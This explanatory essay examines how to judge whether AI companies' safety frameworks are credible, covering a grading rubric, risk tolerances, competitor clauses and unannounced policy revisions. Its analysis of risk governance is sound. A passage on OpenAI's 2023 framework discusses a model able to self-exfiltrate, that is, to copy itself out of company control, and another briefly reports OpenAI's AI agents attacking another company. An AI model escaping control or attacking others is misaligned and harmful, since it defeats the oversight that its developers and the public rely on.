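# How to tell whether an AI safety framework is credible: causal pathways, empirical evidence and expert opinion

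## What is an AI safety framework, and what makes one credible?

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will keep severe risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic damage, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each company sets its own level.

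A framework usually has four parts. In the first, risk identification, the company works out how its models could lead to a catastrophe. It writes threat models, which describe who or what could cause harm with a model and by which steps, and decides at what point the risk would become unacceptable. In the second, risk assessment, the company gathers evidence about a particular model, mostly through capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do the dangerous thing. This part should also state in advance which test results would show that a model has the ability. In the third, risk mitigation, the company lists the safeguards it will put in place at each level of ability, and the point at which it will stop training or releasing a model until it can make the model safe. The fourth, risk governance, covers who checks that staff follow the policy, who outside the company hears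 about test results, and how the company revises the document.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, has five parts because it lists thresholds separately, but the content is much the same. The brief acknowledges that companies have mostly used capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. A model's capabilities are easier to test than the amount of harm that will follow from them.

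A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collects the wording of many such thresholds. A typical one is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards during development as well. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. According to NDTV Profit's *New AI Models, Critical Threshold, And A Design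 Debate*, the company delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, and at first limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users.

### Where frameworks came from

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* (Titus, 2024) recounts how METR, then called ARC Evals, put forward the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and helped Anthropic write the first one. Anthropic published it in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, that July. The larger push came from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks. Four more signed later.

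In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number had more than doubled during 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), so more than half of the frameworks were less than a year old. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and Minimax among the signatories that had not yet published one.

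The twelve documents differ in content. All of them include safeguards for deployed models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in only eight. They also change quickly, so any judgement about a company's framework needs a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The month before, OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

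Newer versions of these frameworks tend to be more complete, but not necessarily better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading companies with more complete frameworks but says these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Counting elements like these shows what a company has written down, but doesn't establish whether the framework as a whole would work.

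### The grading rubric

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, wrote their rubric so that governments, academics and civil society could judge frameworks instead of leaving companies to assess their own. The rubric has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, how likely is it that risk would stay acceptable? | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
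| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework account for uncertainties? | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Difficulty, competence, resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have the means and the independence to act? | Access to resources, autonomy |
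| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review, implementation audits |

The paper proposes recruiting graders through surveys, expert panels or audits. They would grade the framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), based on how far it meets the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes. Effort is an awkward measure of credibility because a company can work very hard on a safeguard that does nothing.

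The paper advises against a single overall grade, because the criteria differ in importance. A framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would be nothing to praise. A footnote does float a formula for anyone who wants a total:

$$(w_1 \times \text{Effectiveness}) \times (w_2 \times \text{Adherence}) \times (w_3 \times \text{Assurance})$$

Multiplying the scores makes some sense, since a score near zero in one category pulls the total down whatever the others are. However, positive weights can't change the ranking, because they combine into one constant, $w_1 w_2 w_3$, that multiplies every framework's total. Making effectiveness count for more would require using the weights as exponents.

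### What credibility means

Alaga and colleagues define a framework's credibility as how likely it would be to keep risks to an acceptable level if the company adhered to it. (Deciding what "acceptable" should mean is a separate and hard problem.) To judge credibility, graders look at what supports the framework's main decisions about threat models, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards.

The paper offers three indicators of credibility, and the first is causal pathways. A clear, logically consistent chain of steps should lead from the framework's components to acceptable risk, and it should rest on reasonable assumptions. For a biological threat, the evaluation might detect the dangerous ability, which triggers a filter on the model's answers. The filter then stops a would-be attacker from getting help, and the attacker has no easy way around it.

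Empirical evidence consists of observations that support that causal chain, from controlled experiments or relevant case studies. Results that other researchers have reviewed and replicated are the strongest evidence. The paper acknowledges that such results will often not exist yet for policies this new, and that evidence from other fields may not apply to AI.

The third indicator is expert opinion, meaning whether scholars and practitioners in AI safety or governance agree that the pathways are credible. The authors rank it below empirical evidence, partly because experts can be biased.

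Evidence and expert opinion both help assess a framework's causal pathways. If a company never states a pathway, experimenters have no definite claim to test, and experts who approve of the framework may each have a different idea of how it works.

The definition concerns the chance that a framework would work, but the indicators measure how much support there is for believing it would, which is slightly different. A framework could in principle work well and still get a low grade because nobody can show that it works. A low grade for credibility is therefore best read as "nobody has good reason to rely on this", which is a weaker claim than "this will fail", though the difference may not matter much to a regulator deciding what to allow.

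### Credibility and its neighbours

Two invented companies help to keep credibility apart from adherence.

Alder's framework is sound, but the company usually doesn't follow it. The framework requires biologists to test, before each release, whether novices with the model get further towards a weapon than novices without it. If they do, Alder must give access only to vetted users and guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Good experiments support each step. However, Alder's product team runs the company and ships most models before the biologists have finished.

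Birch does everything it promises. It gives each model a multiple-choice virology exam on schedule and publishes the score. If a model scores above 80 per cent, Birch switches on a filter that blocks any question containing one of 500 pathogen names. Auditors visit every year and find no lapses. But a user can get past the filter by describing a pathogen without naming it.

Treating adherence as all-or-nothing, the chance that risk stays acceptable is

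$$P(\text{acceptable}) = P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{followed})\,P(\text{followed}) + P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{not followed})\,P(\text{not followed})$$

Credibility is the first term on the right, $P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{followed})$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that risk would stay acceptable with probability 0.3 if a company ignored its framework. Alder's framework has a credibility of 0.95, but Alder follows it only one time in ten, so the overall probability of acceptable risk is $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.365$. Birch's framework has a credibility of 0.35 and Birch always follows it, so its overall probability is 0.35. The public is about equally exposed in both cases, but the remedies differ. Alder needs someone with the power to stop a launch. Stricter compliance checks wouldn't help Birch, which already follows its framework, so it needs different safeguards.

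California law mostly addresses Alder's problem. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law lets each company choose its own standards and methods, then requires it to follow what it published (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Birch could easily comply. Because the law punishes broken commitments but not weak ones, it gives companies some reason to promise less.

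Everyday English adds to the confusion, because people call a promise credible when they expect it to be kept, and in that sense Alder's framework is not credible. Titus uses the word this way in asking for "credible risk mitigation commitments" with governance structures behind them. Titus's example is a clause in Anthropic's first policy that envisaged loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Titus objects that the clause could undermine Anthropic's other commitments whenever the company judged another actor reckless enough. This flaw also falls under credibility in the rubric, because the clause is part of the framework and a company that invokes it to relax its safeguards is still adhering to the framework.

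Transparency is easier to separate from credibility. Birch publishes everything and its filter still leaks, while another company could keep an excellent framework private. The two criteria are linked because outsiders can only judge what they can read. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide or to assess whether its planned responses were adequate. When the wording is that vague, a grader can't say confidently whether a framework is credible.

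Robustness is the hardest criterion to separate from credibility, since both are part of effectiveness. A robust framework still protects against risk when part of its causal story is wrong, for instance when an evaluation misses a dangerous ability or a filter fails more often than the company expected. To allow for such errors, the company might apply safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, use several independent safeguards so that one can fail, or have outsiders look for flaws in the written plan. Alaga and colleagues warn that these measures have drawbacks and may not always be worthwhile. Strictly, their definition of credibility already covers such measures, because a second filter makes the framework more credible if it makes unacceptable risk less likely. The distinction is still useful to graders, who can look under credibility for reasons to believe the causal story and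 under robustness for protection in case it is wrong.

### Why matching best practice is not enough

Alaga and colleagues call credibility "an objective measure" that is not necessarily tied to existing best practice. If all of Birch's competitors adopted the same virology exam and the same list of 500 names, Birch would match every peer. It would then get full marks on a checklist drawn from industry practice, even though the user who describes a pathogen without naming it would get through at all of them.

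The paper suggests, for example, that the ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. Comparing existing frameworks would not produce that answer, because they all assume that training continues.

"Objective" can mislead here, because the same paper lists among its limitations that many of its criteria are difficult to measure objectively and that graders may reach different scores. The rubric treats what graders are estimating as an objective fact, even if they disagree about it. Similarly, how much weight a bridge can carry doesn't depend on how other towns build their bridges, even if engineers disagree about the answer. The graders' estimates are still judgements, and may be rough ones because there is so little evidence to go on.

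Credibility matters because a weak framework can create false security. The authors argue that commitments with weak evidence behind them may be ineffective, misdirected or even counterproductive, and that people may rely on the policy more than they should. For example, a regulator who reads ten clean audit reports on Birch has less reason to look closely at it than at a company with no framework, although the two are almost equally dangerous. Titus similarly worries that companies which appear safety-conscious could make regulation in general seem less urgent. On that view, an ineffective framework can leave the public worse off than none. Good evidence that existing measures work would ease this worry, but in November 2025 Bengio and colleagues concluded that the overall effectiveness of technical safeguards and frameworks "remains uncertain", which they attributed to a shortage of shared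 metrics for how safeguards perform in the real world.

### An earlier list of criteria

The only earlier set of criteria that Alaga and colleagues found was the one by Titus, who drew up nine and tried them on the first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. A framework should, on this list:

1. cover the full breadth of catastrophic risks;
2. state how much risk the company will accept, in terms of likelihood and severity;
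3. define capability levels and thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible;
4. describe the evaluations in detail;
5. commit to particular safeguards in advance;
6. contain safeguards that effectively address the risks;
7. back its commitments with governance that ensures the company keeps them;
8. provide for regular updates;
9. make most results and methods public for models above the lowest risk level.

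A reader could check most of these from the document alone, but not the sixth, which corresponds to credibility in the rubric. Titus calls it perhaps the most important aspect of a framework and the most difficult to evaluate, because in 2024 no empirical studies had examined whether such safeguards prevent catastrophes. Titus therefore recommends that companies err on the side of caution. The rubric improves on this by dividing the question into parts that a grader can assess separately.

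Unlike the rubric, the earlier report includes an application to real text. OpenAI's 2023 framework put a model at the Critical level for autonomy if, among other things, it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", meaning it could copy itself out of the company's control. For a model that had reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, the company promised enough safeguards to bring the risk back down to High. Titus points out that a model that fits the definition can already escape, and that the other safeguards are useless once it has. The plan might still work if OpenAI foresaw the ability and acted in time, but it would then depend entirely on the forecast. Titus would rather the company neither train nor possess a model that comes close to the threshold. The flaw in OpenAI's promise can be found by comparing it with the definition of Critical, without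 an experiment.

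## What counts as acceptable risk, and what does following a framework require?

To call a framework credible is to make a conditional claim: if the company follows it, risk will stay acceptable. Evidence can't bear on that claim until someone has fixed what "acceptable" and "follows" mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups a year try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, that each would succeed one time in a thousand, and that a filter stops 99 per cent of the attempts. The chance of a successful attack in any year is then about

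$$100 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

or one in a thousand. An experimenter could measure the filter perfectly and still not know whether that is acceptable. The company passes if it tolerates one attack in a hundred years and fails if it tolerates one in ten thousand years, on exactly the same evidence. And if the policy lets the chief executive switch the filter off when a rival releases an unfiltered model, the 99 per cent figure covers only some of the ways in which the company could follow its policy.

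### Risk tolerance as a number

A risk tolerance is the highest probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold and looks at how other industries set theirs. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year could expect one such failure every ten years on average.

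The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, industries that use them usually require operators to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

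Many regulators use a curve instead of a single pair of numbers. In general form, the tolerance limits the probability of harm at least as bad as some severity $s$:

$$P(\text{harm} \geq s \text{ within a year}) \leq p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ shrinks as $s$ grows, so the rule allows an accident that kills ten people to be more likely than one that kills a thousand.

A risk limit is hard to interpret without knowing which harms it covers and over what period. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The old limits added up to 90 in a million, so the total barely changed, but anyone who had seen only one of them would have thought the rule three times as strict as it was. Similarly, an AI company that accepts a yearly risk of one in a thousand in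 each of four categories accepts about four in a thousand overall, and five such companies together accept about twenty in a thousand. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of twelve months would suit a company's business cycle, but it would leave out a weapons programme that takes several years.

### How a capability threshold differs

AI companies have mostly defined their thresholds by what a model can do. In the example above, the model's ability affects only one of the three numbers, the success rate of one in a thousand. If twice as many groups start trying, the risk doubles, even though the model is no closer to the threshold. Risk also depends on attackers' skill and willingness, and on how well prepared society is.

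Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and gave less thought to how likely that harm was. This can also make a threshold too strict, for example if no malicious group can get access to the model.

They recommend deriving capability thresholds from risk tolerances. The company first states its tolerance. It then draws up a risk model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. With the filter above and a tolerance of one attack in a thousand years, the company could accept a success rate of up to one in a thousand per group. A more capable model would need a better filter. Outsiders who disagree with the threshold can point to the step they dispute. Without a stated tolerance, nobody can tell whether the threshold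 is too high, because nobody knows how much risk it was supposed to allow.

### The argument over numbers for AI

The main reason to state a risk tolerance is that it refers to harm itself, so a company can't satisfy it by closely monitoring a harmless ability. A tolerance also gives different risks a common unit. A company that measures cyberattacks and pandemics in expected deaths can spend its safety budget where it saves the most lives, although this requires only the estimates, not the limit. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company with a finished model awaiting release to decide that the risk it has just measured is acceptable. And because a tolerance doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it won't go out of date when better ones appear.

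The strongest objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Few incidents have occurred, so estimates rest on modelling and judgement, which are particularly poor for rare disasters. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Some critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose makers can't foresee every use. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but reply that courts face the same problem with causation, and that regulators can specify which effects count.

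A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to split a scenario into stages and have different people estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, the stages might be ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. This helps less if all the assessors underestimate, because the errors multiply. If five assessors each lower their probability by a fifth, the combined estimate is about a third ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) of what their honest estimates would give.

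Most regulators seem to have copied their risk thresholds from other industries, but those thresholds vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Cost-benefit analysis would be a more principled way to set a threshold, but it requires putting a value on things like future scientific discoveries.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies define risk tolerances, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the tolerances. This seems about right. The difficulty of estimating risk is a good reason not to let a numerical tolerance decide releases by itself, but companies should still publish one, because without it nobody outside the company can tell how high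 a risk estimate would have to be before the company stopped.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A tolerance also needs a baseline. An absolute standard limits the total risk, while a marginal standard limits only the risk that a model adds to what other available models already cause.

A sensible argument for the marginal standard is that criminals carried out cyberattacks long before language models existed, so it would be odd to hold an AI company responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer this standard for dangers that AI makes worse rather than creates. They add that the company should express the increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

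However, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the yearly risk of some major cyberattack is 1 per cent, and each new model may add at most half a percentage point to whatever risk is already there. The first release takes the risk to 1.5 per cent, the second to 2 per cent and the tenth to 6 per cent. All ten companies have met the standard. In general, if the starting risk is $R_0$ and each release may add up to $m$, the only limit after $n$ releases is

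$$R_n \leq R_0 + nm$$

which keeps rising for as long as companies keep releasing models. An absolute limit of 2 per cent would have stopped the third release.

The problem is worse when models are close substitutes. Suppose either of two models alone would raise a risk from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, and having both would raise it no further. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk while the other stays available. Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, although together they have tripled the risk. If companies also count models they only expect competitors to release, each can act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

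One fix is to use a baseline that doesn't move. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which determines when a model needs safeguards, compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also uses a moving baseline. When the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of rival companies. Current competitors can therefore influence how strong the safeguards have to be.

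### What the law asks for, and how OpenAI decides

Two legal regimes now require companies to write down how they manage these risks. California's SB 53 requires a framework that sets out how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to keep a safety and security framework covering "systemic" risks, the EU's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

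OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is meant to meet the baseline requirements of both, so it gives a good idea of what a company thinks it has to say about accepting risk. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests against performance levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't establish one, so OpenAI also looks at evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model and outside evaluations. It then makes a "holistic judgment" about which risk tier the model belongs in and considers the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. If it finds the residual risk acceptable, it documents why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold.

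Some of this is useful to a grader. Outsiders could later check a justification that includes the conditions under which it would fail, if they get to see it. OpenAI also treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may find ways to get more out of it.

But the document contains no figure for acceptable risk, although OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm in three of its four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. It is still working out an approach for the fourth, harmful manipulation. A model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" needs more safeguards until they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what both phrases mean. On OpenAI's reading, then, a company can satisfy both regimes by describing how it reaches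 a decision, without naming a probability.

The same gap appears in the company's Preparedness Framework and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of that policy.

| Document | Harm it covers | Highest acceptable probability | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | The CEO or someone the CEO designates; the board can reverse the decision |
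| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Not stated | As above |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", for example | Not stated | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

All three documents give some idea of what counts as severe harm, though OpenAI's two set very different thresholds for it. Anthropic also asks whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. That could be a reasonable standard, but it would allow a large risk if the company expected large enough benefits.

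### When the rules permit almost anything

A precise tolerance would still be of little use if the company could do whatever it liked while following the framework. Write $a$ for an action that the framework permits. Then

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{followed}) = \sum_a P(\text{acceptable} \mid a)\,P(a \mid \text{followed})$$

Suppose a model fails a safety test, and the company can respond with full safeguards, a partial fix or nothing. With invented numbers again, risk stays acceptable with probability 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. If the framework permits only full safeguards, its credibility is 0.95. If it permits all three, the answer depends on the management. Managers who choose full safeguards 20 per cent of the time, the partial fix 50 per cent and nothing 30 per cent give

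$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$$

If the managers' successors choose 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the figure drops to about 0.46, even though the policy hasn't changed. Research on the safeguards can improve the estimates of 0.95 and 0.6, but it can't show what the managers will do. A framework that permits almost any action is almost no help in predicting what a company will do, because the company can follow it and still do what it would have done anyway. Such a framework will also score very well on adherence, because it is very hard to break.

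Real frameworks lie somewhere in between. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards on a High model "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject that recommendation or decide without the group, so releasing a model against the group's advice would be consistent with the framework. The rule for Critical models is much firmer. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, although it writes that specification itself.

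There are decent reasons to leave room for judgement. A company bound by a fixed test score might have to release a model that its own experts had found dangerous in a way the test missed. Anthropic dropped pre-specified evaluations in 2024 partly for this reason. Discretion can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI reports that it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had, but it doesn't promise to do this every time.

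### Clauses tied to competitors

Other clauses let a developer loosen its framework in response to a competitor's actions. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also assess that the change doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

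Under these conditions, two companies with the same clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower theirs. If it released a model with no safeguards, even a weak filter would count as more protective. OpenAI would still have to judge that overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, but that would be easy to argue with a dangerous model already available. The level of safety required of OpenAI therefore depends partly on its least careful competitor, and experiments on OpenAI's own safeguards can't predict what that competitor will do.

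### Anthropic's changed commitment

Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Read literally, this is credible almost by definition, because if a company deploys a model only when the risk is acceptable, the risk from its deployed models is acceptable. The only doubts are whether the company can tell when the risk is unacceptable and whether it would then stop.

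Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing create new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make such groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

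An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promises a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A highly capable model is one that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The second situation is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed to match their level of risk reduction. The appendix contains no promise to delay in the more awkward case where a careless competitor is close behind. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments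 related to competitors.

The company's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Some safeguards may also be too difficult for a single company to put in place. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable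 state hackers, as "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe an earlier revision that makes the change look smaller. The second version of the policy broadened the narrow emergency clause in the first, to which Titus had objected. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic could therefore already weaken its old commitment if competitors were careless. The new commitment starts lower and becomes stricter if competitors are careful or if Anthropic is well ahead.

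They still think dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have been embarrassing, and keeping it would have sent a strong signal that the danger was real. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment anyway won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will lower their own commitments. Finally, they point out that Anthropic still mostly grades its own work. Independent review of its new Risk Reports is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

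Other critics are angrier about the broken expectation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, had already answered this objection in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so, though he concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his piece recalls that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to.

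Williams and Freund were somewhat dismayed at first but came to a more favourable view. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company won't honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The new Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months, cover some internal models and give an overall assessment of risk.

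Anthropic could follow its policy and still deploy a model that it says is dangerous in absolute terms. The policy commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic no longer claims that following its own plan keeps risk acceptable. It makes that claim only for its recommendations, and only if the whole industry adopts them.

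### Changing the rules

A company can also change its framework and then follow the new version. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often companies do this without telling readers what changed. The study compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies and tracked 710 commitments. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible person, strength, consequence or disclosure. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

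Eight of the 12 pairs of framework versions came with some account of the revision. Together, these eight pairs contained 392 material changes, and a reader couldn't properly identify 252 of them (64 per cent) from the accounts. The accounts didn't mention 118 changes (30 per cent) at all. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change. The other four pairs, all from xAI, had no account.

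Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across the twelve pairs, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of these 230 changes and 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined a threshold for AI research by reference to doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It removed that figure in a revision and, when announcing the revision, described the thresholds as sharpened. Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0 and, on the stricter measure, failed to identify 58 of them. It publishes a marked-up comparison, or redline, with most of its recent versions, but not with that one.

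These counts are somewhat uncertain. AI models from Anthropic did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two further models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, although the overall rates moved by just a few points. Zhu also counted changes that both strengthened and weakened the text as weakenings. Leaving those out lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 per cent. The study also measures only wording, so a company that drops a useless commitment is counted as weakening its text even though no one is less safe.

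The law regulates revision to some extent. According to Zhu, SB 53 gives a company thirty days to publish a materially modified framework with a justification. The EU code requires signatories to assess their framework yearly, keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu proposes. Silence was no less common in the five pairs completed after SB 53 took effect (67 per cent) than in the three completed before (60 per cent), though eight pairs are too few to show much.

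There can still be good reasons to revise a framework, such as correcting mistakes. OpenAI used to check its safeguards by re-running its capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it called this approach flawed and switched to testing how well each safeguard works. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessments after every three months of improvements to a model. It found that this pushed staff to put running tests often ahead of running them well, so it extended the interval to six months. A coder might well record that change as a weakening, although it may have made the policy more likely to work. Williams and Freund also argue that frameworks have to evolve as the risks grow, and that the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too early.

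A grader needs to tell whether a company is changing its framework because it has learned something or because it is backing away from its commitments. Anthropic sets a reasonable test for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The same test would be sensible for the commitments themselves. The amendment procedure also matters because it is part of what the company is following. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. OpenAI has thirty days after updating its Frontier Governance Framework to publish the changes and its reasons for the material ones. Either company could therefore relax a rule and release a model under the new wording before outsiders had time to object. A notice period would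 prevent this, particularly if a weaker rule couldn't apply to any model the company had already begun to test.

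## How can the causal story behind a framework be written out and checked?

For a framework built on capability thresholds, the causal story is a chain of five links:

1. The threat model covers the harms that matter.
2. The threshold lies below the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous.
3. The evaluation detects that ability in time.
4. The company applies the safeguard, and the safeguard works.
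5. The residual risk is within the tolerance.

Each link carries an assumption, and each can break while the others hold.

### Where the chain can break

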